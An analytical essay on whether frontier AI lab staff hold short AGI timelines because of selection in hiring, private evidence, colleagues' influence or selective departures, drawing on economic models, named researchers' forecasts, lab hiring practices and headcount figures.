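"Temperament" stands for anything that shortens a person's timeline and draws them to a lab without making them a better judge of AI, such as general optimism or a love of science fiction. If temperament explains why staff arrived with a forecast of 8 years, an outsider should give that forecast no weight. But private evidence then reduced the staff's forecast from 8 years to 5, a factor of 1.6, and an outsider who saw the same evidence should presumably reduce a forecast of 20 years by a similar factor, to 12.5. So even when staff have learned something real, an outsider should not simply adopt their forecast, because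 most of the gap between 5 and 20 years existed before they learned it.

If selection favours good judgement, the outsider should accept the first part of the gap instead of discounting it, even if the staff learned nothing after joining. In that case, the people drawn to labs said 8 years because they had read the public evidence correctly, and the other qualified people were wrong. An outsider who thinks that half of each part of the gap, on a log scale, is informative would estimate 10 years.

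The correlation doesn't show which of the table's two rows applies. Staff say 8.3 years whether ρ is 0.5 because optimists like labs or because good judges do. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether people who later joined labs had made more accurate forecasts than their peers about things that have since happened. It would also help to know whether they ever lengthened their timelines when progress disappointed them, as a good judge sometimes should and a pure optimist rarely would.

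Departures complicate the table. If people saw the inside evidence, found it unimpressive and left, their opinion of it should count as much as that of the people who stayed. In the example where half moved to 5 years and half to 12.8, the evidence shortened as many timelines as it lengthened, so an outsider who could hear from both halves would have no reason to change their own.

### Why choosing a field produces optimism about it

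The model takes ρ as given. People tend to choose what they have overestimated, as Van den Steen argued in a 2004 article, and this is a reason to expect ρ to be above zero even if no special type of person goes to work at a lab. A student who happens to overestimate how close human-level AI is will find a lab more attractive than an equally cheerful classmate who happens to underestimate it.

Santos-Pinto and Sobel point out in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* that everyone in that model thinks their own choice is at least as good as anyone else's and that the others overestimate their chances. The excess optimism grows with the spread of people's beliefs and the number of projects they can choose from. These two quantities correspond closely to σ and the intensity of selection in the model of the labs. If errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard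 deviation of one, someone who picks the option with the highest of two estimates overestimates its value by 0.56 on average. With ten estimates, the average error is 1.54. Talented engineers with many careers open to them are therefore more exposed to this error than people with few options.

The mechanism has some experimental support. In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they did not know about this effect, and were overoptimistic about the options they chose. In the theory behind the studies, people overestimate those options even before choosing them, whereas theories of motivated reasoning explain the optimism by what people want to believe. If people choose careers the same way, the resulting error belongs to the part of the gap that existed before people joined a lab.

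Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, found that people distort information while they are making a decision, which adds to their overconfidence. Someone who spends a month deciding whether to apply to a lab could shorten their timeline in that time, before anyone at the lab has told them anything. An interviewer who asked for their forecast on the day they applied would record the shortened one as their original view.

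In Van den Steen's 2004 model, people also credit their successes to their own choice of action, blame failures on outside factors, and overestimate their control over the outcome. At a lab, a researcher who believes in scaling would therefore treat a successful training run as proof that scaling works and blame a disappointing one on bad data or a bug. Private evidence would then shorten staff timelines more than it should, because the people who receive it already believe in scaling. The gap could still be divided between selection and evidence, but selection would account for some of the effect attributed to evidence.

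In *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, Van den Steen (2011) considers people who update their beliefs correctly but start with different assumptions about how reliable each piece of information is. They give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate and too little to information whose precision they underestimate. Overall, they become too sure of their final estimate, and this tends to get worse as they receive more data. Lab staff who see a lot of internal data could therefore be both better informed and more overconfident than outsiders. An outsider might reasonably move toward the staff's central forecast while ignoring how certain they sound.

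Selection can also distort what people learn from others' experience. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who look at earlier projects that gave the same signal as the one they are considering, and invest if the average return was high enough. But they see only the projects that someone carried out. Other investors, using their own signals, turned down many of the rest, so the visible projects were better than average. Investors who do not allow for this become overoptimistic and invest too much. A newcomer to a lab who studies its past large training runs may face a similar problem, since colleagues will have approved only the ideas that looked promising in small tests.

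### How firms come to share a belief

These mechanisms work on individuals one at a time. Van den Steen's 2010 model covers whole firms. In it, screening and self-sorting mean that people who join a firm already hold different beliefs from those who don't, and learning directed by a manager then changes their beliefs further. It is hard to tell whether evidence or influence caused that later change.

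The model predicts that shared beliefs will be stronger among a firm's more important employees. At a lab, those employees are also likely to have the most access to unreleased models and training results. If senior researchers had shorter timelines than junior ones, the cause could be private evidence, or it could be that senior researchers share the leadership's beliefs more closely regardless of what they have seen. To tell which explanation was right, the lab would have to compare people of similar seniority with different access.

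Shared beliefs should also be stronger in older and more successful firms. Van den Steen uses this to question the common view that a strong culture makes a firm perform well, since good performance may instead produce the strong culture. A frontier lab's commercial success is therefore poor evidence that its shared timeline is correct, because success would tend to make its staff agree whether or not the timeline was right.

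### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Social scientists have faced this problem with other beliefs. Klein (2007), in *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, asks whether living in Berkeley or studying sociology makes people left-wing, or whether left-wing people are more likely to choose them. The ideal study would put two nearly identical groups into different institutions and compare their beliefs later. Klein's example is a paper by Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who used the allocation of land titles to squatters as a natural experiment.

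No lab is likely to hire people at random, but something close to it may happen by accident. Some people accept an offer and then lose a visa lottery, or get an offer that a hiring freeze soon cancels. Others narrowly pass or fail the interviews. Comparing the people who missed out in these ways with those who joined would come close to Klein's ideal, but there may be few of them, so most of the evidence would have to come from following ordinary applicants.

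Asking applicants for forecasts before they receive an offer would measure the difference that exists before anyone joins. Comparing applicants with equally qualified people who never applied would show the strength of self-selection, and comparing hired applicants with rejected ones would do the same for hiring selection. An outside body would need to collect the answers and keep them from the lab, because applicants would otherwise say what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. Asking students a year or two before they look for work would be better still, because of the distortion that Boyle and colleagues describe.

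People who declined an offer are the most useful comparison group for measuring how forecasts change after joining. They passed the same interviews as the staff, so hiring selection affected both groups alike. Some will have declined because they doubted the lab's timeline, so the groups may start with different forecasts, but researchers can still compare how much each group's forecasts change. For example, suppose joiners moved from 8 years to 5 while decliners moved from 9 to 7.2, all counted from the same day. Joiners would have reduced their forecasts by a factor of 1.6 and decliners by 1.25. Joining would then account for a factor of 1.28, which is about 18% of the log gap between 20 years and 5, instead of the 34% calculated from the joiners' answers alone. The study would have to separate out decliners who went to a rival frontier lab, since they also have private evidence and enthusiastic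 colleagues.

Such a study would not need to be large to detect an effect of that size. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms, about 65 joiners and 65 decliners would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The hardest part might be finding 65 people who turned down an offer from a frontier lab and did not join another.

Surveying the same employees repeatedly after they join could help separate the effect of private evidence from the influence of colleagues. If evidence is responsible, forecasts should change suddenly when staff learn of a result, but not on teams that haven't heard about it. Outsiders' forecasts should shift in the same direction once the lab publishes it, and disappointing results should lengthen timelines. If colleagues are responsible, newcomers' forecasts should drift toward their team's average whether results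 are good or bad, and drift back if they transfer to a more skeptical team. The effect of financial interest is harder to isolate, but researchers could compare forecasts before and after a large change in the value of employees' shares, provided no important technical news arrived at the same time.

Forecasts made after people leave a lab would be another check, because leavers stop working with their colleagues but keep what they know. Their timelines should lengthen again over the following months if colleagues' influence had shortened them, but should mostly stay the same if private evidence had, at least until that evidence became out of date. Researchers should compare each leaver's forecasts with that person's earlier ones, since leavers as a group may have doubted short timelines all along. The clearest cases would be people who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a partner's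 new job.

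## Did staff expect advanced AI soon before they joined, and do labs hire for that belief?

No frontier lab appears to have published forecasts that its staff made as applicants. The nearest substitute is what staff happened to write or say before they joined. Dated documents are better evidence than recollections, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

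### A forecast older than DeepMind

In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock…*, that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working through his beliefs more carefully, he still thought 2025 the most likely year, but the average of his distribution was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, would arrive before 2028.

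Legg's predicted date has barely moved in seventeen years, and it can't have come from DeepMind's private evidence because he chose it before DeepMind existed. He has credited Ray Kurzweil's publicly available book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which argued from the steady growth of computing power.

Legg may still have learned something at the lab, because a forecast of 2028 becomes harder to justify as 2028 approaches without AGI. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time) with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. Counted from the start of 2012, the peak is 13 years away and the mean 16. In such a distribution the mean divided by the peak equals e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.37 and the median falls in late 2026. His original forecast therefore put about half the probability before November 2026, and only about 15%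 of the remainder before 2028. Someone who started with that forecast and learned only that AGI had not arrived by November 2026 should have moved their median to about 2031.

Going from 15% to 65% takes evidence about ten times as likely if AGI arrives before 2028 as if it doesn't. Minimal AGI may be easier to reach than what Legg had in mind in 2009, which would account for part of the change. The rest presumably came from the progress of the 2020s, most of which outsiders watched too. A forecaster can therefore keep the same date and still have learned a good deal, though in this case nobody can say how much of that learning depended on working at DeepMind.

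### Scaling before timelines

Ilya Sutskever believed in larger models well before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton published *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, about a network that recognized photographs far better than its rivals. They wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available" (GPUs are the chips used to train neural networks). In a conference talk two years later, Sutskever said that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed.

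Both statements concern well-defined tasks such as labelling pictures and translating sentences, and neither gives a date for human-level AI. A researcher in 2012 could easily have expected bigger networks to keep improving at vision while thinking general intelligence was a century away. The statements are good evidence that Sutskever believed in scaling before OpenAI existed, but much weaker evidence that he had a short timeline.

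Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, first encountered scaling in speech recognition. He worked at the Chinese search company Baidu on *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which found that the system's error rate fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training data. He joined OpenAI the following year. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei recalled wondering at first whether the pattern was peculiar to speech. The results of GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, persuaded him that language would follow the same pattern, and he saw them before the public did.

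Amodei believed in scaling before he joined OpenAI, but his belief was narrower then than it is now, and private evidence helped to widen it. A survey that asked only whether he believed in scaling before he joined would have missed that change, and the researchers would have attributed his views to selection. Many lab staff may likewise have been selected for a general inclination to expect rapid AI progress, then formed their specific forecasts through their work. A before-and-after study could detect this only if it included questions about specific milestones.

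### Two recruits with published views

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 that he presented as his median future. In it, companies pour money into ever larger models, chatbots spread, and AI assistants are part of ordinary life by 2026. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024. He had no access to unreleased models when he wrote the story, so he must have based his expectations on public information.

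His case fits two of the explanations about equally well. OpenAI may have gained an employee who already shared a belief common among its staff, or one who had shown unusual skill at reasoning about where the technology was going. The scenario is evidence of both, and a hiring manager who admired it would not have needed to decide which mattered.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left an even fuller record. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and came to lead a team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. The team initially summarized those beliefs as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". It wanted outsiders who did not trust the organization to be able to read the arguments and point out errors. Before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character, Carlsmith set out his views on the company and the technology in *Leaving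 Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic, and thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also acknowledged that working there might change his opinions. A company can be an echo chamber, he wrote, and people are "quite epistemically permeable". As precautions, he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares lose value. But he left open the possibility that he would learn things that brought him closer to his colleagues' views, since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions.

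Carlsmith's post gives no date for advanced AI, but in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of advanced planning across the tasks that confer power in today's world. That is far from expecting them within a few years. He may well have shortened his timeline between 2021 and 2025, as many people did. The published record shows that he firmly believed advanced AI was dangerous before he joined a lab, but it is less clear on how soon he expected it to arrive.

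He also joined partly because, after years of writing about frontier AI development from a distance, he wanted direct contact with it. He expected to learn a great deal even if he did not stay. People like him choose to join out of curiosity about private evidence, and it isn't obvious whether that kind of self-selection makes forecasts earlier or later.

### People who arrived unconvinced

Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University before he co-founded Anthropic. In a 2025 talk at the startup investor Y Combinator, he recalled that friends kept telling him AI was getting exciting, but he was very skeptical because people had been working on it for fifty years. He then worked with OpenAI on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing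 power, data and model size increase over many orders of magnitude. Kaplan says the precision of those curves convinced him that AI would keep improving.

That evidence was private for some months, until the team published it and any outsider could examine the same curves. Some did, and came to believe in scaling, while others thought that lower prediction error need not lead to human-level intelligence. Kaplan's conversion shows that evidence from inside a lab can change a skeptic's mind, but the curves no longer gave lab staff an advantage once they were published.

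Noam Brown, known for building AI that beat professional poker players, joined OpenAI in 2023. He has recalled thinking in 2021 that models would need a general way to use more computing power while working on an answer, and that finding one might take a decade. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before replying. Brown and his colleagues had seen early results well before the release, which gave OpenAI researchers a good reason to shorten their timelines that outsiders didn't have. However, Brown had gone to OpenAI to work on reasoning, so he must already have thought progress was possible.

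Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had taught Sutskever, worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. He has mentioned that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and that many copies of a digital model can pool what each one learns, which brains can't do. Google published examples of PaLM's explanations in 2022, although outsiders couldn't use the model then. The argument about copies doesn't require inside access.

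Hinton kept his longer timeline through most of a decade at Google, which had a financial interest in AI and many enthusiastic researchers. If working there influenced people's timelines very strongly, his should have shortened sooner. He changed his mind when many outsiders were also changing theirs, as the 2022 and 2023 surveys of published researchers showed. His change looks more like a response to public progress than an effect of working at Google.

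Kaplan, Brown and Hinton all say that evidence or argument changed their minds, but nearly everyone would say that. Few people would tell an interviewer that their colleagues' confidence had swayed them, and those who were swayed might not have noticed. Such accounts are fairly good evidence of which results impressed people, but they are a poor measure of social influence.

### Why famous cases mislead

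Counting these cases would tell us very little about lab staff in general. Legg and Kokotajlo might count as evidence for selection, and Kaplan and Brown for private evidence, but Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, and these individuals became well known for reasons closely connected with their beliefs.

Founders are the most misleading group to look at. Hardly anyone starts a company to build AGI if they expect it to take more than a century, so a group of founders will nearly always have had shorter timelines than their peers. This selection is much weaker for an engineer who joins years later after comparing several job offers. Success then filters the founders again. Few people would look up Legg's 2009 blog post if DeepMind had closed in 2013, and others who posted confident forecasts at the time presumably went on to do something else. The early opinions of today's lab leaders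 are therefore weak evidence of foresight, though some of them may have had real insight.

Public accounts from converts to short timelines have a different bias. Journalists and podcasters like to ask what changed someone's mind, so they are less likely to interview an employee who arrived expecting human-level AI in 2060 and still does. Employees who grew more doubtful may have left. People's recollections may also be selective. Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, has often said that they planned DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project and that it is on track. He may remember the plan perfectly, but he would have had less reason to repeat it if the project had gone badly.

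Reporting on a whole company avoids some of this. In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao said she was surprised to find quasi-religious movements around the ideas that AGI could solve all of humanity's problems or could kill everyone. That suggests strong beliefs were shared well beyond the founders. But Hao didn't say when people came to hold them, so her account fits a lab that hires believers as well as it fits one whose staff become believers after joining.

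### What labs ask of applicants

The labs' documents mostly don't state a timeline, though one might expect them to if labs selected people for short timelines. In *Introducing OpenAI*, its December 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI wrote that "it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but doesn't say when it expects that to happen. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic defines its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, also without giving a date. Of these documents, Anthropic's *Core Views* comes closest to stating a timeline, with "perhaps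 in the coming decade".

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles. One is to put the mission first, which the company calls the final arbiter in its decisions. Another is to keep in mind that AI could bring unprecedented risks and unprecedented benefits. Interviewers ask technical candidates about their experience and what motivates them, and ask other candidates what draws them to the work. For non-technical roles, Anthropic says it wants "a genuine interest in the mission". Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 could honestly express that interest in an interview and agree with both principles.

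According to the same page, about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no machine learning experience before they joined, which complicates the idea that the staff had long expected advanced AI soon. They might still have read about scaling for years, as Kokotajlo did, and changed fields because of it. But they can't have formed their views by training models professionally, and some had probably thought little about timelines before they applied. New hires from this group would be well worth surveying when they arrive.

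OpenAI has been more explicit about AGI as a goal. In October 2023, Semafor reported that the company had replaced the core values on its careers page with a new list beginning with "AGI focus". Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the company's charter. Paying employees for their commitment could strengthen their beliefs as well as select for people who already hold them, so this evidence bears on influence after joining at least as much as on hiring.

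A job advertisement can assume more about AI than a lab's general mission statement does. The news site 404 Media reported that in April 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist to study what follows AGI. A researcher who thought AGI was impossible would be unlikely to apply, and one who thought it was a century away would probably prefer to work on something else. The advertisement therefore selects for people who think AGI is near enough to work on, even without a question about dates.

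Softer filters could have a similar effect. Anthropic advises candidates to put independent research, open-source contributions or a thoughtful blog post at the top of their resume. That makes sense if the company wants able people without conventional credentials, but people who write about AI in their spare time are more likely than others to think it is important and close. Anthropic's application forms have also asked candidates "Why Anthropic?" and told them that the company values the answer highly. An applicant who expects AI to transform the world within five years will find that question easier to answer than one who just wants an interesting job.

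### Mission, risk and dates

People debating how labs hire often conflate three beliefs: that building advanced AI well is a worthwhile mission, that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that it will arrive soon. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without holding the others.

Yann LeCun founded Facebook's AI research lab in 2013 and stayed at the company, now Meta, until 2025. He believed in the mission of building human-level AI, but he argued that large language models would not achieve it and dismissed fears of extinction. Carlsmith was nearly the opposite, a new employee who was convinced of the danger, doubted the companies and had not publicly committed to an early date.

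Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. That month he published *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, in which he said he would not be surprised if language models could outperform experts at most cognitive work within three to five years. He also would not be surprised if in five years they were better than current models only in ordinary ways. His uncertainty evidently hadn't kept Anthropic from hiring him, which counts against the idea that confidence in a short timeline is a requirement. But one case can't show that a lab is indifferent to timelines, especially when the candidate is a well-known specialist.

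Labs that select for commitment to the mission or concern about risk could end up with staff who have short timelines without intending to, because these beliefs are correlated. Suppose that among qualified people, worry about AI has a correlation of 0.5 with having a short timeline and 0.6 with joining a lab, and that nothing else connects timelines with joining. The correlation between timelines and joining, ρ in the earlier model, is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If a tenth of qualified people join, this indirect selection lowers the typical forecast from a median of 20 years among qualified people to 11.8 years among staff. The correlations are guesses, but they show how a lab that has never asked applicants about their timelines could still have staff with noticeably shorter ones.

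Concern about AI risk shaped who first joined Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many had also been involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. But they may not all have expected advanced AI very soon. When Anthropic started in 2021, the best-known forecast from that community was Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, which compared the computing power that training might require with estimates for biological brains. Its median forecast was about 2050. People who left other jobs to join a new company training large models probably expected advanced AI sooner than that, but their coming from this community is stronger evidence that they worried about AI risk than that they had short timelines.

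Short timelines and fear of AI also drive people away from labs. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan writes, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They would have had little reason to protest if they thought that prospect was decades away. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Such people will not apply, however soon they expect AGI. So believing that AI is close makes some qualified people more likely to join a lab and others less likely, and ρ reflects only the net effect.

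### Four fifths of Anthropic's staff are new

Even if labs began with a core of people who expected advanced AI soon, they have since hired so many others that the core may no longer matter much. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Amodei told Fridman in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of that year, then deliberately slowed down, reaching 900 to 950 over the next three months. According to Contrary Research, an investment research firm, he was looking for experienced staff and for physicists who learn quickly. He also told Fridman that he would rather have a hundred able people who shared the mission than a thousand of whom only two hundred did.

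The slowdown did not last. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the company's stock-offering filing, which lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The later figure is consistent with Nolan's count of more than 5,000. At least 82% of the September 2026 staff had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. At most 6% had been there since the end of 2023, and at most 2% since the start of that year. So the people whose early beliefs are best documented are a tiny part of the workforce whose forecasts need explaining.

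The investor Paul Kedrosky has estimated that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is an outsider's inference from the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has disclosed no such figure. The estimate is at least arithmetically plausible. If headcount grew at a constant percentage rate from 940 to 5,300 over those 21 months and nobody left, it doubled every 8.4 months, which would also be the median tenure. If Anthropic instead added the same number of people each month, the median would be nearly 13 months. Kedrosky's figure therefore provides almost no information beyond the headcounts, and it depends on a guess about when in that period the hiring happened.

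Pay gives people who have no interest in AGI a reason to apply. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the updated prospectus that compensation cost Anthropic an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.3 million a year, although much of it is stock and a few very large packages may raise the average. An engineer who expects human-level AI in 2060 might well take a job at that pay. The headline of Nolan's article mentions "IPO hopefuls" alongside the effective altruists. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains true to its original vision.

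In the earlier model, pay that appeals equally to everyone adds to the score that decides who joins without adding anything related to timelines. Suppose ρ was 0.5 when Anthropic was small, and pay has since become as important as everything else put together, so that it doubles the variance of the score. ρ then falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. With a tenth of qualified people still joining, the typical staff forecast lengthens from 8.3 years to 10.8. If the lab now also takes a fifth of qualified people instead of a tenth, it lengthens to 12.2. (Stock would weaken this effect if it especially attracts people who expect the company to succeed.)

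Dilution on that scale should be visible in a survey, but the August 2026 staff poll shows little sign of it. Of the 1,334 respondents, 91%, or about 1,214, expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Early believers would account for as much of this result as possible if all 940 employees from the end of 2024 were still at the company, answered the poll and said yes. Even then, 274 (70%) of the other 394 respondents, all recent recruits, must have said yes. If the poll reflected the actual mix of old and new staff, at least 89% of recent recruits said yes, compared with 39% of US adults.

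The newcomers mostly share the expectation, whatever attracted them. They either held it before they joined or acquired it within 21 months, and in many cases much sooner. They could have acquired it quickly, because new staff soon work with AI agents all day, among colleagues who take rapid progress for granted. Anthropic may also still be selecting for it. According to the company's Form S-1, its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, so the people who wrote its original account of AI can keep deciding what it looks for in recruits. In Van den Steen's model, screening recruits for a shared belief helps that belief survive turnover.

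Views among engineers outside the labs have also changed. In 2021, expecting human-level AI within a decade was unusual even among specialists, and a lab that wanted staff who expected it had to look for them. By 2026 most software engineers have used agents that do much of their job, and a recruit who came for the salary may have a short timeline for the same reasons as friends at other companies. Answers to the Nobel question don't distinguish that recruit from someone like Legg, who has expected AGI since before most of the new staff finished school.

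## Who leaves frontier labs, and are they the sceptics?

The beliefs of a lab's staff depend on who leaves as well as who joins. If people with longer timelines leave at higher rates, the typical timeline among those who remain can shorten without anyone changing their mind, but this happens more slowly than one might expect.

Suppose a lab that hires nobody starts with 50 believers in short timelines and 50 skeptics, and each year loses 10% of its believers and 20% of its skeptics. After one year it has 45 believers and 40 skeptics, so believers make up 53% of the staff. The ratio of believers to skeptics grows by 12.5% a year, so believers make up 64% after five years and 76% after ten. Reaching 91%, the share of Anthropic's staff who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, would take nearly 20 years.

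Hiring weakens the effect. If the lab replaces everyone who leaves with recruits who are evenly split, the share of believers levels off at two thirds. At that point believers outnumber skeptics two to one, so equal numbers of each leave and are replaced. If the lab instead doubles in size every year, still with evenly split recruits, believers level off at only 52%. If believers forecast 5 years and skeptics forecast 20, the typical forecast (again a geometric mean) starts at 10 years and falls to 7.9 at the lab that stays the same size and to 9.7 at the lab that doubles.

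Anthropic has grown faster than that, from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, or by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, if recruits were evenly split between believers and skeptics, believers would make up only about 55% of staff even if half of all skeptics and only a tenth of believers left every year. Selective attrition therefore can't have contributed much to the 91%. It could matter more at a lab that grows slowly, or among the senior researchers who joined a fast-growing lab in its early years.

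Testing the example against real labs would require retention figures broken down by what employees believe, and no frontier lab appears to publish any. There is one clue about overall turnover. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI by October 2026, as saying that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Growth alone could explain this, because OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, shortly before he arrived. Anyone who joined then would be among the longest-serving staff today even if nobody had left. The remaining evidence is the reasons that individual leavers have given.

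### Doubting the method without doubting the date

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic to have left. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, he left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn from video and physical interaction instead of text.

LeCun's views seem to have been much the same before and after he left Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* records his forecast from his time there. Fortune (2025) reported that he said on a podcast that year that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). At a summit in India in 2026, someone asked him whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive in the near term. He answered "Possibly not in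 mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Superintelligence is a harder milestone than AGI, so the two forecasts aren't directly comparable.

LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, a company with a large financial interest in AI, without adopting a short timeline, which shows that a skeptic can stay a long time. But as the founder of Meta's research lab, he could direct some of its work toward his own ideas. An ordinary engineer who thought language models were a dead end would have had less reason to stay.

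François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, left Google in November 2024. Three months earlier, he had told a conference in Seattle that language models could not scale to AGI. But he is hardly a sceptic about timelines. According to an interview summary published by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he pointed to around 2030, although its wording ("significant developments") could mean something short of AGI. His company is pursuing AGI through program synthesis, in which a computer writes programs to solve new problems. He is also an imperfect example of a lab employee, because much of his work at Google was on Keras rather than the company's most capable models.

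Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and led the work on its reasoning models, including o1. He left in January 2026 to explore research that is "hard to do at OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

Part of his reason was that he had changed his mind about the method. OpenAI trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that work. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek said he once thought scaling this up would lead directly to AGI. He now believes AGI also needs continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its training ends, and the ability to perceive more than text. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry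 Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of another interview, he argues that when a current model fails at a problem, it has no good way to update what it knows and soon becomes "hopeless", whereas intelligence keeps probing until it finds a solution.

Even so, Tworek thinks AGI will likely arrive by 2029. In a survey that asked only for a date, he would have counted as a believer in short timelines both before and after he changed his mind. His revision is also a rare documented case of inside experience making someone less optimistic. He had followed the scaling of reinforcement learning more closely than almost anyone, found the method less powerful than he had hoped, and moved his timeline slightly later, as someone who responds to evidence should.

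Tworek's former colleague Bob McGrew, who was OpenAI's head of research, disagrees with him about whether current methods are enough. After leaving, McGrew argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no further breakthrough is needed. The two must have seen many of the same results, so either the inside evidence up to their departures didn't settle the question, or one of them misread it.

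LeCun, Chollet and Tworek all went on to found companies that make sense only if the big labs' method lacks something important. The Decoder reports that Tworek's company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms and model designs beyond those now in use. A founder who needs investors has reason to say both that the current method is insufficient and that success is close. Tworek and Chollet presumably believe what they say, since they gave up good jobs to act on it. But they exchanged one financial interest for another when they left, so their forecasts are not disinterested.

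Departures like these make a lab's staff agree more about method but hardly change the dates they give. According to Stellar Moments, Tworek said that a hundred researchers who think the same thing are essentially one researcher. He was talking about the search for new ideas, but his point also applies to forecasts. If everyone who thinks continual learning is missing has left, those who stay could all be wrong about 2029 for the same reason.

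### Leaving because the danger seems near

Many of the most public departures have come from people who disagree with the sceptics. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, several former employees told Nolan.

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AGI approached. That August he told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, about 16 remained. He thought those leaving were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. A loss of nearly half within a year is more than twice the skeptics' departure rate in the example above, and nearly five times the believers' rate. The count comes from a critic of the company, and some of those people may have moved to other teams. Still, people who choose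 to work on AGI safety probably expect AGI sooner than most of their colleagues do, so OpenAI was losing believers quickly.

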